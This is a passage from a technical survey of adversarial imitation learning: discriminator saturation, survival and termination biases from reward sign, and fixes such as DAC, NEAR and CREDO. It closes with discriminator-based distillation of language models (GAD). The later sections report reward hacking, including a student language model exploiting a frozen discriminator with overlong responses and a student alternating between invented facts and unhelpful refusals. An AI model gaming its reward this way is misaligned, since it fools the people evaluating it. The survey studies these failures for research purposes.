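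The reward formula affects how soon the signal vanishes. If D is 0.001 for one action and 0.002 for another, their rewards differ by only 0.001 with −log(1 − D), but by 0.69 with the logit. However, a discriminator this confident may not have learned to distinguish two bad actions reliably, so the larger gap may be mostly noise.

Diwan and colleagues tested whether perfect separation happens with AMP. They trained a walking policy on 74 motion clips for 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, then paused it and retrained the discriminator to tell the policy's movements from the clips. In every case the discriminator reached 100 per cent accuracy within 75 iterations. Its slope fell towards zero, and so did its output on the policy's movements.

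The experiment shows that a discriminator could separate the two sets of movements, but not that AMP's training normally stalls. In a normal run the policy keeps changing, so the discriminator never trains against a fixed target. Diwan and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial methods still work about as well as their alternatives, but they leave the question open. All three policies were at an early stage, since full training on the walking task took 60 million samples. The discriminator also lacked AMP's usual least-squares loss, which is meant to prevent stalling.

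### A reward learned without an adversary

Diwan and colleagues propose to avoid the contest altogether. Their method, NEAR, learns a reward from the recorded movements alone and then freezes it, much like the SMP method described earlier. It has two stages:

1. Add random noise to the recorded movements at 50 levels, from very heavy to almost none. Train a network to assign each noisy movement a number, called its *energy*, so that the direction in which the energy rises fastest points back to the original movement. (In physics low energy usually marks the likely states, but NEAR reverses the sign.)
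2. Train the policy by reinforcement learning with the energy as its reward. Start with the energy for the heaviest noise, switch to a lighter level when the policy has improved by a set proportion, and switch back if it gets worse.

As in SMP, heavy noise helps a policy that is still far from the data, and light noise captures fine detail. NEAR reduces the noise gradually (*annealing*), whereas SMP uses several levels at once.

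The comparison with AMP covered six kinds of movement, with five training runs for each. The table gives the average error in body position, in metres, with the standard deviation across runs. "Mummy walk" is a stiff, stylised walk.

| Movement | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
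| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

AMP had the lower error on four of the six movements and tied on walking. Its advantage was largest with a single clip. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to learn the whole distribution of movements, which is hard with so little data, whereas AMP only needs a classifier. NEAR did better on smoothness, matching the recorded person more closely on four of the six movements.

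NEAR's error varied more between runs than AMP's on five of the six movements, so the results do not show that NEAR trains more reliably, even though unstable training is the main argument against AMP. Although NEAR's network is frozen, its reward function changes whenever the noise level does. At the lower noise levels, the return often dropped after a switch. Annealing the noise level instead of keeping it fixed lowered the error on the crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94, but made no real difference to walking or running.

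NEAR did well with an added task reward. On a task that combined running with reaching a target, its task return was 1.74, compared with −0.15 for AMP. On a task that combined reaching a target with punching it, AMP scored slightly higher and varied much less. NEAR also took somewhat longer to train overall, for example 25 minutes instead of 18 for walking, because it has to learn the energy first.

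### Divergence

The policies so far have mostly been *stochastic*, meaning they may choose different actions in the same state, whereas a *deterministic* policy always chooses the same one. A deterministic policy usually learns using a *critic*, a network that estimates the total future reward of an action. It can also reuse old data, so it needs far fewer trials.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that GAIL can train faster but less reliably with deterministic algorithms than with stochastic ones. They combined GAIL with three deterministic algorithms and two stochastic ones, then trained each combination 11 times on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, changing only the random seed. More than 36 per cent of the deterministic runs failed, usually near the start, and did not recover. The stochastic runs all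 converged, but took about ten times as long.

On Walker2d, four of the 11 runs with SD3, the newest of the deterministic algorithms, had exploding gradients. The gradient sets the size of the policy's update, so one enormous value can wipe out what the network has learned. In several of the deterministic runs, the discriminator also gave the expert's samples a probability close to 1 of being real. The probability never got that high under PPO, one of the stochastic algorithms.

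To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues treat a deterministic policy as the limit of a stochastic one whose actions vary less and less around an average. The gradient of a Gaussian policy contains the factor

(expert's action − policy's average action) / variance

If the two actions differ by 0.1, this factor is 10 at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 1,000 at a standard deviation of 0.01. It grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. A stochastic policy with a fixed variance keeps the factor bounded, which is why, in their account, it avoids the explosion.

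The proof does not explain why this factor would dominate. The same formula multiplies it by the probability density that the policy gives to the expert's action, which shrinks much faster than the factor grows. For a difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the density is about 10⁻²⁰, so the product is close to zero. The experiments are good evidence that these deterministic runs failed while the discriminator was overconfident, but weaker evidence that the proposed mechanism caused the failures. Many failed runs also had rewards near zero, so stalling may have contributed.

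The proposed remedy, CREDO, limits the influence of samples that the discriminator classifies too confidently. Before each discriminator update, the pseudocode discards any expert sample for which −log(1 − D) is 5 or more, which corresponds to a D of at least 0.993, so the discriminator gets no further training on expert samples it already recognises almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues describe this as clipping the reward at 5, but the policy's own rewards have no explicit cap.

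With CREDO, far fewer SD3 runs ended with a return of zero on the three tasks, and training remained about ten times as data-efficient as with PPO. Wang and colleagues try to explain why the logit reward makes deterministic training steadier than −log(1 − D) does by proving that the logit exceeds a given threshold over a smaller range of D. But at their threshold of 5, both ranges cover about the top 0.67 per cent of possible values and differ in width by less than 1 per cent, so the difference is unlikely to be the main reason.

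The failure rate may not apply to every deterministic method. Kostrikov and colleagues also used a deterministic algorithm, but they limited the discriminator's slope with a gradient penalty. Wang and colleagues do not list one among their settings.

### Noise and gradient penalties

Several general remedies make the discriminator's task harder or its output smoother, such as adding random noise to its inputs. Suppose the driver merges at 25 metres per second and the agent at 26. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both speeds makes the two sets of samples overlap, and the ideal logit for a speed x becomes 25.5 − x. The agent's average reward is then −0.5, which the agent can raise by slowing down slightly.

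The amount of noise matters because the logit's slope in this example is 1 divided by the noise variance. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is 100, the agent's average logit is −50, and D is again practically zero. With a standard deviation of 10, the slope is only 0.01, which gives the agent almost no signal to distinguish the two speeds. NEAR's annealing uses many noise levels in turn, which avoids having to choose one.

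A gradient penalty limits the slope without adding noise. A function is *Lipschitz-continuous* if its output changes by at most some constant L times the change in its input. If the penalty keeps L at 1 per m/s for the logit, the logits for 25 and 26 m/s can differ by at most 1, so the discriminator might give them D values of 0.62 and 0.38. A merge at 35 m/s can then earn much less than one at 26 m/s, which was impossible with the perfect discriminator. In practice the penalty, like AMP's, applies only at sampled points, so the limit is approximate.

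Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) make the strongest claim for gradient penalties in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They study methods that combine a deterministic policy, a critic and a store of old rollouts, and report that the agent learned almost nothing in their set-up without a limit on the reward's slope. They qualify the claim by noting that they used modest, affordable hardware.

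One explanation begins with the *deadly triad*, a known weakness of critics: a critic tends to become unstable if it is a neural network, learns partly from its own predictions, and trains on data from older policies. A discriminator's reward makes each of these problems worse. The reward is itself a network's estimate, so the critic accumulates the discriminator's errors as well as its own. The reward also changes during training, so the critic's target shifts with the reward as well as with the critic's own predictions. The discriminator, like the critic, also trains on data from older policies.

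A steep reward can make the critic's estimates differ greatly between similar actions. Suppose two nearly identical actions lead to states a small distance apart, and that distance stays constant. With a reward slope of L and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference in total discounted reward can reach 100L times the distance. If the distance instead grows by 2 per cent per step, it grows faster than discounting shrinks later rewards, and the possible difference has no limit in an endless task. Blondé and colleagues call this effect *compounding variations*. Limiting the reward's slope reduces the problem but can't remove it when the environment magnifies small differences.

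They also tried two methods that rescale the critic's targets to a standard range. Neither helped, and in some tests they made performance much worse. Both rely on running statistics, which soon go out of date early in training because the reward changes so quickly. This supports their view that the reward's steepness and instability cause more trouble than its scale.

Other researchers have weakened the discriminator by shrinking its network, adding random noise to its labels or restricting how much information it can use. Blondé and colleagues compared the simplest of these techniques and found that the gradient penalty offered the best balance of performance, computation and ease of use. This result supports using the penalty with critics and stored data, but not the broader claim in their title, because agents in the original GAIL experiments matched or came close to the expert on most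 tasks with a stochastic policy and no such penalty.

### The comparison of half a million agents

Most of these remedies come from papers that test one change against a few baselines. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) varied more than 50 design choices within a single framework and trained over 500,000 agents. These choices included the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the reward formula, the network sizes and the method of regularising the discriminator (discouraging it from fitting its training samples too closely).

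The study confirmed that regularising the discriminator is important, but techniques from ordinary classification often did about as well as gradient penalties, which limit the discriminator's slope. These techniques included *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and *weight decay*, which keeps the network's weights small. This counts against the view that a limited slope (Lipschitz continuity) is strictly necessary. More plausibly, the discriminator has to be kept from becoming too sharp or too confident, and several techniques can do this. Algorithms that reuse old data also needed far fewer simulator trials, so designers have good reason to want them to work even though they are less stable.

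Researchers usually create demonstrations by training an agent on the true reward and recording it, because this is easy and the expert's score is known. The study used both these artificial demonstrations and recordings of people. Its most important warning is that settings chosen on artificial demonstrations can perform badly on human ones. A likely reason is that a trained network acts consistently on the same inputs that the imitator receives, whereas people hesitate, vary their approach and respond to things outside the recorded state.

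The demonstrations in the C-GAIL and CREDO experiments came from trained agents, which limits what the evidence for these methods can show. NEAR and AMP used recordings of people, but the recordings did not include the people's actions, and the experiments covered movements rather than tasks with a definite goal.

### Training the policy inside the discriminator

In *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020) remove the step in which reinforcement learning trains the policy on the discriminator's reward. This is a more radical approach than steadying the contest between discriminator and policy.

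Their method builds on the discriminator of Finn and colleagues, which contained the agent's known probabilities and left only the reference density to learn. Barde and colleagues write that unknown part as a policy too:

D = P_new / (P_new + P_old)

P_old is the probability that the current agent would take the actions in a trajectory, and the designer can calculate it. P_new is the same probability under a second, trainable policy. The probabilities of the environment's responses are identical in both terms and cancel, so the designer doesn't need to know them.

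Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current agent and collect its trajectories.
2. Train D to distinguish them from the expert's trajectories, adjusting only the new policy.
3. Make the new policy the current agent.

D can match the ideal discriminator only if the new policy's probabilities equal the expert's, so training D also trains the new policy. In the motorway example, the agent accelerates in 10 per cent of merges and the ideal D for accelerating is 0.75. To match that value, the new policy must accelerate in 0.1 × 0.75/0.25, or 30 per cent, of merges, as often as the driver does. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, one round would be enough. In practice, more rounds are needed because demonstrations are few and training is imperfect.

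Barde and colleagues' method has no critic and no separate reward for the policy to maximise, which removes the source of the compounding errors that Blondé and colleagues describe. They report that it was competitive with standard imitation methods on a variety of tasks and took about half as much work to implement and run. It requires the expert's actions, so unlike AMP, it cannot learn from motion capture alone.

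Perfect separation is still a danger without reinforcement learning. If the new policy makes each of the expert's actions only 10 per cent more likely than the old policy does, the probability ratio over 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and D is 0.9999. Barde and colleagues therefore also offer versions that compare shorter stretches of behaviour or single steps. These are easier to train, but the single-step version uses only the probability of each action in a given state and leaves out how often each policy reaches that state. For the car on the slip road, it would keep the term for braking but lose the one for having stopped.

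## How the form of the reward biases when an agent ends an episode

Even when training is stable, the sign of the reward can determine when an agent ends an episode, regardless of what the demonstrations show. This effect is called a *survival bias* when it favours long episodes and a *termination bias* when it favours short ones.

### A preference that comes from the formula

Suppose an episode on the slip road ends when the car merges. The discriminator is untrained and gives D = 0.5 for everything the car does, so the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.693 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that merges in ten steps collects 0.693 · (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 6.6. A car that creeps along the slip road forever collects 0.693/0.01, or about 69.

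| Reward, with D at 0.5 | End after one step | Merge in ten steps | Never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 6.6 | 69.3 |
| log D | −0.69 | −6.6 | −69.3 |
| Logit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With −log(1 − D), which is always positive, the car does best by never merging. With log D, which is always negative, it does best by ending the episode at once, even by hitting a barrier. The discriminator has learned nothing yet, so these preferences come entirely from the sign of the reward, because many implementations count everything after the end of an episode as worth zero. AMP's style reward ranges from 0 to 1, so it also favours long episodes.

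The earlier result that each reward formula corresponds to a measure of distance from the expert assumes that all episodes have the same length, as *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* points out.

Training the discriminator does not remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes back from the second state to the first once before finishing. The ideal discriminator gives the backward step a reward of zero, because the expert never takes it. But it lets the agent repeat the expert's first move, which earns 0.69 each time, before earning 1.10 for the final move. The looping path therefore earns 2.44 in total, more than the 1.78 for the direct path.

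Even an exact copy of the expert would increase its total reward by adding the loop. D would be 0.5 for both of the expert's moves, and the loop would raise the total from 1.38 to 2.05.

### Why the logit can still mislead

The logit is zero when D is 0.5, so in the table it favours neither long nor short episodes. Early in training, however, the discriminator can easily tell a clumsy agent from the expert. If D is 0.1 at every step, the logit is −2.2. Merging in ten steps then gives a return of −21, while hitting the barrier after one step gives only −2.2.

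For an ideal discriminator, the logit averaged over the agent's own behaviour equals minus the KL divergence of the agent from the reference. This average is never positive, and it is zero only when the agent matches the reference. In the earlier example with three ways of merging, it was −0.22. The agents furthest from the reference therefore have the strongest incentive to end the episode early.

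*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in simulated traffic, where a vehicle's episode ends if it collides or leaves the road. When the logit is the reward, the vehicles often learn to end their episodes as fast as possible. An earlier project dealt with this by adding 5 to every reward, but whether 5 is enough depends on the discriminator. If D is 0.05 for the agent's behaviour, the adjusted reward is 2.1. If a better discriminator lowers D to 0.005, the adjusted reward is −0.3, and crashing again gives a higher return than continuing.

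Konstantinidis and colleagues instead recompute the constant each training round to keep the average reward at a target the designer chooses. They suggest that adding a constant encourages survival without changing which behaviour is best by the discriminator's standard, but that is true only when episodes have a fixed length. In their simulator, the constant helps because it gives the agent more reward for surviving longer. This is reasonable where every early ending is a failure, but it would be a mistake in a task the agent should finish.

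### Scores that reflect the bias

A reward bias that suits the benchmark can make an imitator look successful. In Hopper, an episode ends when the one-legged robot falls over, so any constant positive reward teaches it to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with the reward −log(1 − D) and an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. Without using any demonstrations, the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning. Survival bias could account for a sizeable difference between two methods that use different reward formulas, although it does not by itself explain the near-expert scores in the original GAIL experiments.

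The study of half a million agents, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found the same effect more widely. In five of its ten tasks, an episode ends early if a simulated robot falls or a robotic hand drops a pen, so longer episodes go with better performance. Without a correction for the bias, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas in tasks where episode lengths varied. This advantage disappeared with the correction that Kostrikov and colleagues propose, described below. The logit then did best in every environment with demonstrations from trained agents, with log D slightly behind, but −log(1 − D) still did best with human demonstrations.

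Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, compared six reward formulas on three simulated robots. The three formulas that are always positive worked well on all three robots. The logit did as well on HalfCheetah, but in the detailed results it was no better than random actions on the other two. They conclude that a reward need not be logarithmic. However, the sign of the reward seems to have mattered more than its shape, because the logit did well only on HalfCheetah, where episodes do not end early and the sign can't affect their length.

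*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny tasks designed to isolate this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or leave for a third state, which ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one task, so the agent should stay, and −1 per step in the other, so it should leave. The expert demonstrates the right choice in each task.

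Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL on both tasks. Each matched the expert on one task and did worse than random on the other. Two prolonged the episode even when the expert ended it early, and the third ended it early even when the expert continued. A benchmark score for "GAIL" therefore means little unless the reader knows which reward the code used and how it handled the end of an episode.

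One precaution is to make all episodes equally long. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of these methods, warns against environments whose episodes vary in length. An episode typically ends because the agent has succeeded or failed, so its length can reveal part of the true reward that the agent is supposed to learn from demonstrations.

### A learned reward for what follows the end

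Kostrikov and colleagues' method, *discriminator-actor-critic* (DAC), keeps episodes of different lengths, but an agent that finishes one enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave. Reinforcement learning has long used absorbing states as a formal device, with a reward fixed at zero. In DAC, the discriminator instead supplies the absorbing state's reward, as it does for every other state.

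DAC adds one number to the description of every state, which is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 otherwise, and sets the absorbing state's other numbers to zero. At the end of each finished expert or agent episode, it records the move into the absorbing state and one step spent there. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert would have ended the episode.

If D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.693 per step both before and after the episode ends. A car that merges in ten steps and a car that never merges both receive a total of 69.3, so the survival bias is gone. In the three-state task, an exact copy of the expert also receives 69.3, and adding the loop now lowers its total to 68.6.

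The discriminator can also penalise ending an episode too soon. If the expert's episodes last 1,000 steps and the agent's last 50, the absorbing state makes up one in 1,001 of the expert's samples and one in 51 of the agent's, so the ideal logit there is about −3.0. The agent receives this penalty at every step after the episode ends, so the total penalty for ending early is large.

A designer could calculate the total reward after an episode ends directly, as γ/(1 − γ) times the absorbing state's reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than letting the critic learn the value step by step. A likely reason is that, with a discount factor of 0.99, the calculation multiplies any error in the absorbing state's reward by 99.

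"Discriminator-Actor-Critic" (DAC) tested its correction, a learned reward for absorbing states, on a simulated robot arm, using tasks for which the reward −log(1 − D) has the wrong bias. The arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality. DAC learned quickly, but without the correction the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

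Zhang and Wang's paper cites an attempt to reproduce DAC that could not match all of DAC's published results. The case for the absorbing state is stronger than that suggests, because separate researchers, in the much larger study, called it crucial when episodes vary in length.

The same mistake can occur without a discriminator. IQ-Learn, a method that learns the value of each action directly from demonstrations, also assigns the absorbing state a value of zero. *LS-IQ* (2023) shows that an IQ-Learn agent did not consistently reach its goal because the method did not penalise the wrong endings enough. To correct this, LS-IQ learns the absorbing state's value too.

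### Learning from stored experience

DAC's tenfold saving in simulator steps comes from reusing old rollouts, which it keeps in a *replay buffer*. In one of Kostrikov and colleagues' examples, replacing TRPO with PPO cut GAIL's steps from 25 million to about 10 million, but TRPO and PPO both learn mainly from new rollouts.

DAC recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator whenever it draws a step from the buffer, because the discriminator has changed since the agent collected that step and the old reward would be misleading. With four demonstrations per task, DAC outperformed GAIL in every MuJoCo environment within the first million steps.

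### Tasks that can end in more than one way

A termination bias may do little harm if an episode can end only in success. Jena and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on neutral rewards is the source of the earlier names for the three formulas, distinguish survival environments from task-based ones. They argue that existing reward functions fail in task-based environments with several terminal states.

For example, the car on the slip road can merge in ten steps or hit a barrier after one. Suppose the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for normal driving and 0.01 for hitting the barrier. If the reward is log D, merging has a return of −6.6 and crashing has a return of −4.6, so the car does better by crashing, even though the discriminator scores the crash as unlike the driver's behaviour. If the reward is −log(1 − D), merging has a return of 6.6 and crashing almost 0, but creeping along forever could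 have a return of 69. If the reward is the logit, merging has a return of 0 and crashing −4.6, so the car should merge.

Jena and colleagues propose a neutral reward, which can take either sign. They report that it outperformed existing versions of GAIL on tasks with one terminal state and with several, and that it overcomes both biases. The claim about bias is too strong if it covers the whole of training. If D for normal driving is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the total reward for merging is −8.1 under the logit, and hitting the barrier is again the better choice. The traffic researchers still had to correct for this bias in 2025.

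DAC is also limited here because its absorbing state is the same however the episode ended. The reward after the end is therefore the same for a merge and a crash, so the agent has to learn the difference from the rewards for the steps before the end.

### Searching for a formula automatically

Chirra and colleagues began their search with the three common formulas and FAIRL's. In each of ten generations, they gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini 20 pairs of formulas with their scores, and it wrote one new formula for each pair. This produced 200 candidates in about three hours.

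To score a candidate formula, they trained agents with it on MinAtar's simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders. They then measured the *Wasserstein distance* between the agents' behaviour and the expert's, which is roughly how far one set of samples would have to move to match the other. The ten best formulas went on to the next generation.

The winning formula, where x is the logit, was

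reward = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

Since sigmoid(x) is D, this simplifies to D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). It is 0.25 when D is 0.5 and approaches 1 as D approaches 1. When D is 0.1, it is 0.001, compared with 0.105 for −log(1 − D). Chirra and colleagues suggest that the formula works because it gives almost no reward for near-random behaviour. In their tests, the full formula did better than either of its two factors alone.

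The formula still has a survival bias. With D at 0.5, an agent earns 2.4 for finishing in ten steps and 25 for never finishing. This bias is useful in Space Invaders, because the game ends when the player loses. Chirra and colleagues list the top five formulas from each of two searches on that game. Eight of the ten can never be negative, and the other two never fall below −0.04. The search may therefore have selected partly for survival bias, not only for a clearer learning signal.

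On Space Invaders, the new formula reduced the distance from the expert by 20 per cent and raised the return by 12.5 per cent relative to −log(1 − D), the best of the starting formulas. Chirra and colleagues then tested it on two other MinAtar games and five simulated robots. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, it scored 0.66 on Asterix and 1.01 on Breakout, compared with 0.52 and 0.85 for −log(1 − D). The logit and log D did poorly on the games, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to lose quickly.

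Every episode in the robot tasks lasted 1,000 steps, so the new formula did not have this advantage there. It still had the highest average score, but the logit had a slightly higher median and did better on Reacher.

Another of their comparisons separates the two effects more clearly. It includes the reward √(p/q) − 1, which comes from the squared Hellinger distance. Like the logit, this reward can't be positive on average over the agent's behaviour when the discriminator is ideal.

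| Task | Episode length | Discovered formula | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | varies | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Breakout | varies | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| Ant | fixed | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| HalfCheetah | fixed | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hopper | fixed | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| Reacher | fixed | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Walker2d | fixed | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The squared Hellinger reward was no better than random play on the games, yet it was close to the discovered formula on most of the robots and well ahead on Reacher. Much of the discovered formula's advantage on the games therefore seems to come from avoiding negative rewards. (A score of 1.65 on Hopper means that the agent outscored the expert, not that it imitated the expert well.)

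The advantage also depends on how the designer regularises the discriminator. On the three MinAtar games together, the discovered formula beat −log(1 − D) under three of the five regularisation settings, including a gradient penalty and weight decay. It did worse than −log(1 − D) with no regularisation (0.80 against 0.85) and with an entropy bonus (0.61 against 0.73). A conventional numerical search with the same budget of 200 trials found a formula that did worse than the language model's on six of the eight tasks but scored 1.27 on Asterix, almost twice as much.

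## Discriminators as moving reward models for language models

A language model's output also determines when its episode ends, because the model can stop after any word. Researchers who train language models against a discriminator mostly avoid the bias from the reward's sign, because they score each whole response once and compare it only with other responses to the same prompt. Excessive length is still the clearest symptom of reward hacking in their experiments.

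In this setting, the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action. The reference is often a larger model, the *teacher*, whose answers a developer wants a smaller *student* to reproduce, a process called *distillation*. If the teacher is a commercial product, the developer usually receives only text, without the probabilities needed to compute a KL divergence. The standard alternative, *sequence-level knowledge distillation* (SeqKD), trains the student to predict the teacher's responses word by word. SeqKD is behavioural cloning for text and has the same weakness, because the student is trained to continue text the teacher wrote but has to continue its own text when it is used.

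In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead train the student on its own responses, with a discriminator as the reward model. They call this method *generative adversarial distillation* (GAD).

### Scoring whole responses in pairs

GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer. It takes a prompt and a complete response and produces a single number, the score s. Training compares two responses to the same prompt x and minimises

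loss = −log σ( s(x, teacher's response) − s(x, student's response) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the *Bradley–Terry* loss, which developers also use to learn rewards from human preferences. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the teacher's response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

Only the gap between the scores matters, so raising both by the same amount changes nothing. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score is

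s(x, y) = log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) + c(x)

Here p is the teacher's probability of giving response y, q is the student's, and c(x) depends only on the prompt x. Apart from c(x), the score is the logit reward used in later methods based on GAIL.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) then updates the student. It samples eight responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. The results, called *advantages*, determine which responses become more probable. Scores of 1, 2 and 3, for example, would give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Subtracting the average removes c(x), along with any preference that comes only from the sign of the reward. GAD also includes a small KL penalty, with the same coefficient (0.001) as the accompaniment system described earlier.

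### Results against supervised training

Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used them to train five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the first pass through the data, a warm-up, the student learned by SeqKD and the discriminator learned to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. In the remaining two passes, the student and discriminator trained against each other. Training used only the teacher's stored responses and took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors for the largest student.

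GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then marked both that answer and the student's out of ten. The score is the student's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means the two answers received equal marks. The table covers held-out LMSYS prompts, on which the teacher scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens per response.

| Student | Score before | Score, SeqKD | Score, GAD | Tokens before | Tokens, SeqKD | Tokens, GAD |
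|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

GAD outscored SeqKD for every student, both here and on three sets of prompts from other sources. SeqKD sometimes made the student worse on those other sets. On one of them, Dolly, the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 to 48.2 with SeqKD but rose to 50.4 with GAD. Human evaluators also preferred GAD, which won more than half of its comparisons and lost fewer than 30 per cent in almost every pairing.

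These scores measure quality, not closeness to the teacher. A perfect imitator would have matched the teacher's 51.7 on LMSYS, but the largest GAD student scored 52.1. SeqKD students scored lower than GAD students but shared more short word sequences with the teacher. Chi and colleagues conclude that SeqKD memorises local phrasing while GAD captures the teacher's overall style. In a toy problem where the student was too simple to match the whole teacher distribution, the SeqKD student spread its probability over all the teacher's outputs, while the GAD student concentrated on the ones it could reach. This concentration is expected when minimising reverse KL, the divergence that corresponds to the logit.

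GAD's advantage over SeqKD varies in later replications. Ma and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and used three other models as judges. Averaged over four prompt sets, GAD's lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge.

### Why the student needs a head start

The warm-up keeps the discriminator from winning too easily. When Chi and colleagues skipped the student's warm-up on Qwen2.5-7B, the LMSYS score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below SeqKD. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. Replacing the pairwise loss with GAIL's ordinary classification loss lowered it almost as much, to 47.9.

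The same kind of stalling seen in the robot experiments would explain most of this pattern. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies on a similar learned reward, has no separate discriminator warm-up. Its student starts from supervised training on a different set of demonstrations, so the student may not resemble the teacher at first.

Competition mathematics may be a severe case of the same problem. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GAD to train Qwen3-4B on responses from GPT-5.2. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, rose only from 24.2 to 27.5 per cent. Accuracy reached 62.5 per cent when the teacher graded the student's responses directly, and 65.0 per cent when it used a list of criteria written for each problem. These alternatives have one advantage over GAD, because the teacher evaluates new responses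 throughout training and can check their mathematics, while GAD's discriminator has only the teacher's stored responses to learn from. Even so, the result suggests that telling strong solutions from weak ones is not enough to teach a student to solve the problems.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

Developers usually train a reward model once and then freeze it. Chi and colleagues tested freezing the discriminator too. They trained a student by SeqKD for one epoch, stopped updating it, and trained a discriminator on its responses for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and resumed training the student with the discriminator's score as the reward.

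After about 300 steps, the student was producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536 and far from the teacher's style. The discriminator had learned to recognise the faults of one particular student. It had presumably seen few or no responses like these labelled as the student's, so it had not been trained to score them low. The car in the earlier motorway example overshot for the same reason.

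With a co-trained discriminator, overlong responses soon become examples of the student's behaviour, and their scores fall. Chi and colleagues report that GAD remained stable for thousands of steps with no sign of reward hacking. (Their standard schedule has about 2,400 steps, roughly 1,600 of them adversarial.)

This comparison is good evidence against freezing the discriminator, but the claim of stability needs qualifying. Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and, for each experiment, reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with responses of acceptable length. They did not say what range they accepted. This procedure excludes checkpoints with overlong responses, the symptom they used to detect hacking, so a run could show that symptom at some stage and still contribute a normal-looking score. The evidence for stability is therefore the training curve in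 the comparison with the frozen discriminator, not the consistently good scores across five students.

Even the selected checkpoints show some growth in length. On LMSYS, all five GAD students wrote longer responses than the teacher, by 13 to 33 per cent. Chi and colleagues attribute this to GAD preserving the length of the original model's responses. That roughly fits the results on another test set, Vicuna, but not those on LMSYS, where the original models averaged between 322 and 345 tokens, close to the teacher's 329. The judge is also instructed to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. The growth could be harmless or a mild form of the same exploit, and the experiments don't show which.

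Length is only one possible symptom. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can settle on shared errors. It recommends checking the evaluator against outside preferences or maintaining strong competition between the two.

### Faults missing from the latest samples

A co-trained discriminator can also lose its ability to detect faults that the student has stopped producing. Suppose a student often invents facts, the discriminator learns to give such responses low scores, and the student switches to unhelpful refusals. If every new training example is a refusal, the discriminator is no longer trained to recognise invented facts, and its scores for them may rise again as its weights change. The student can then return to inventing facts.

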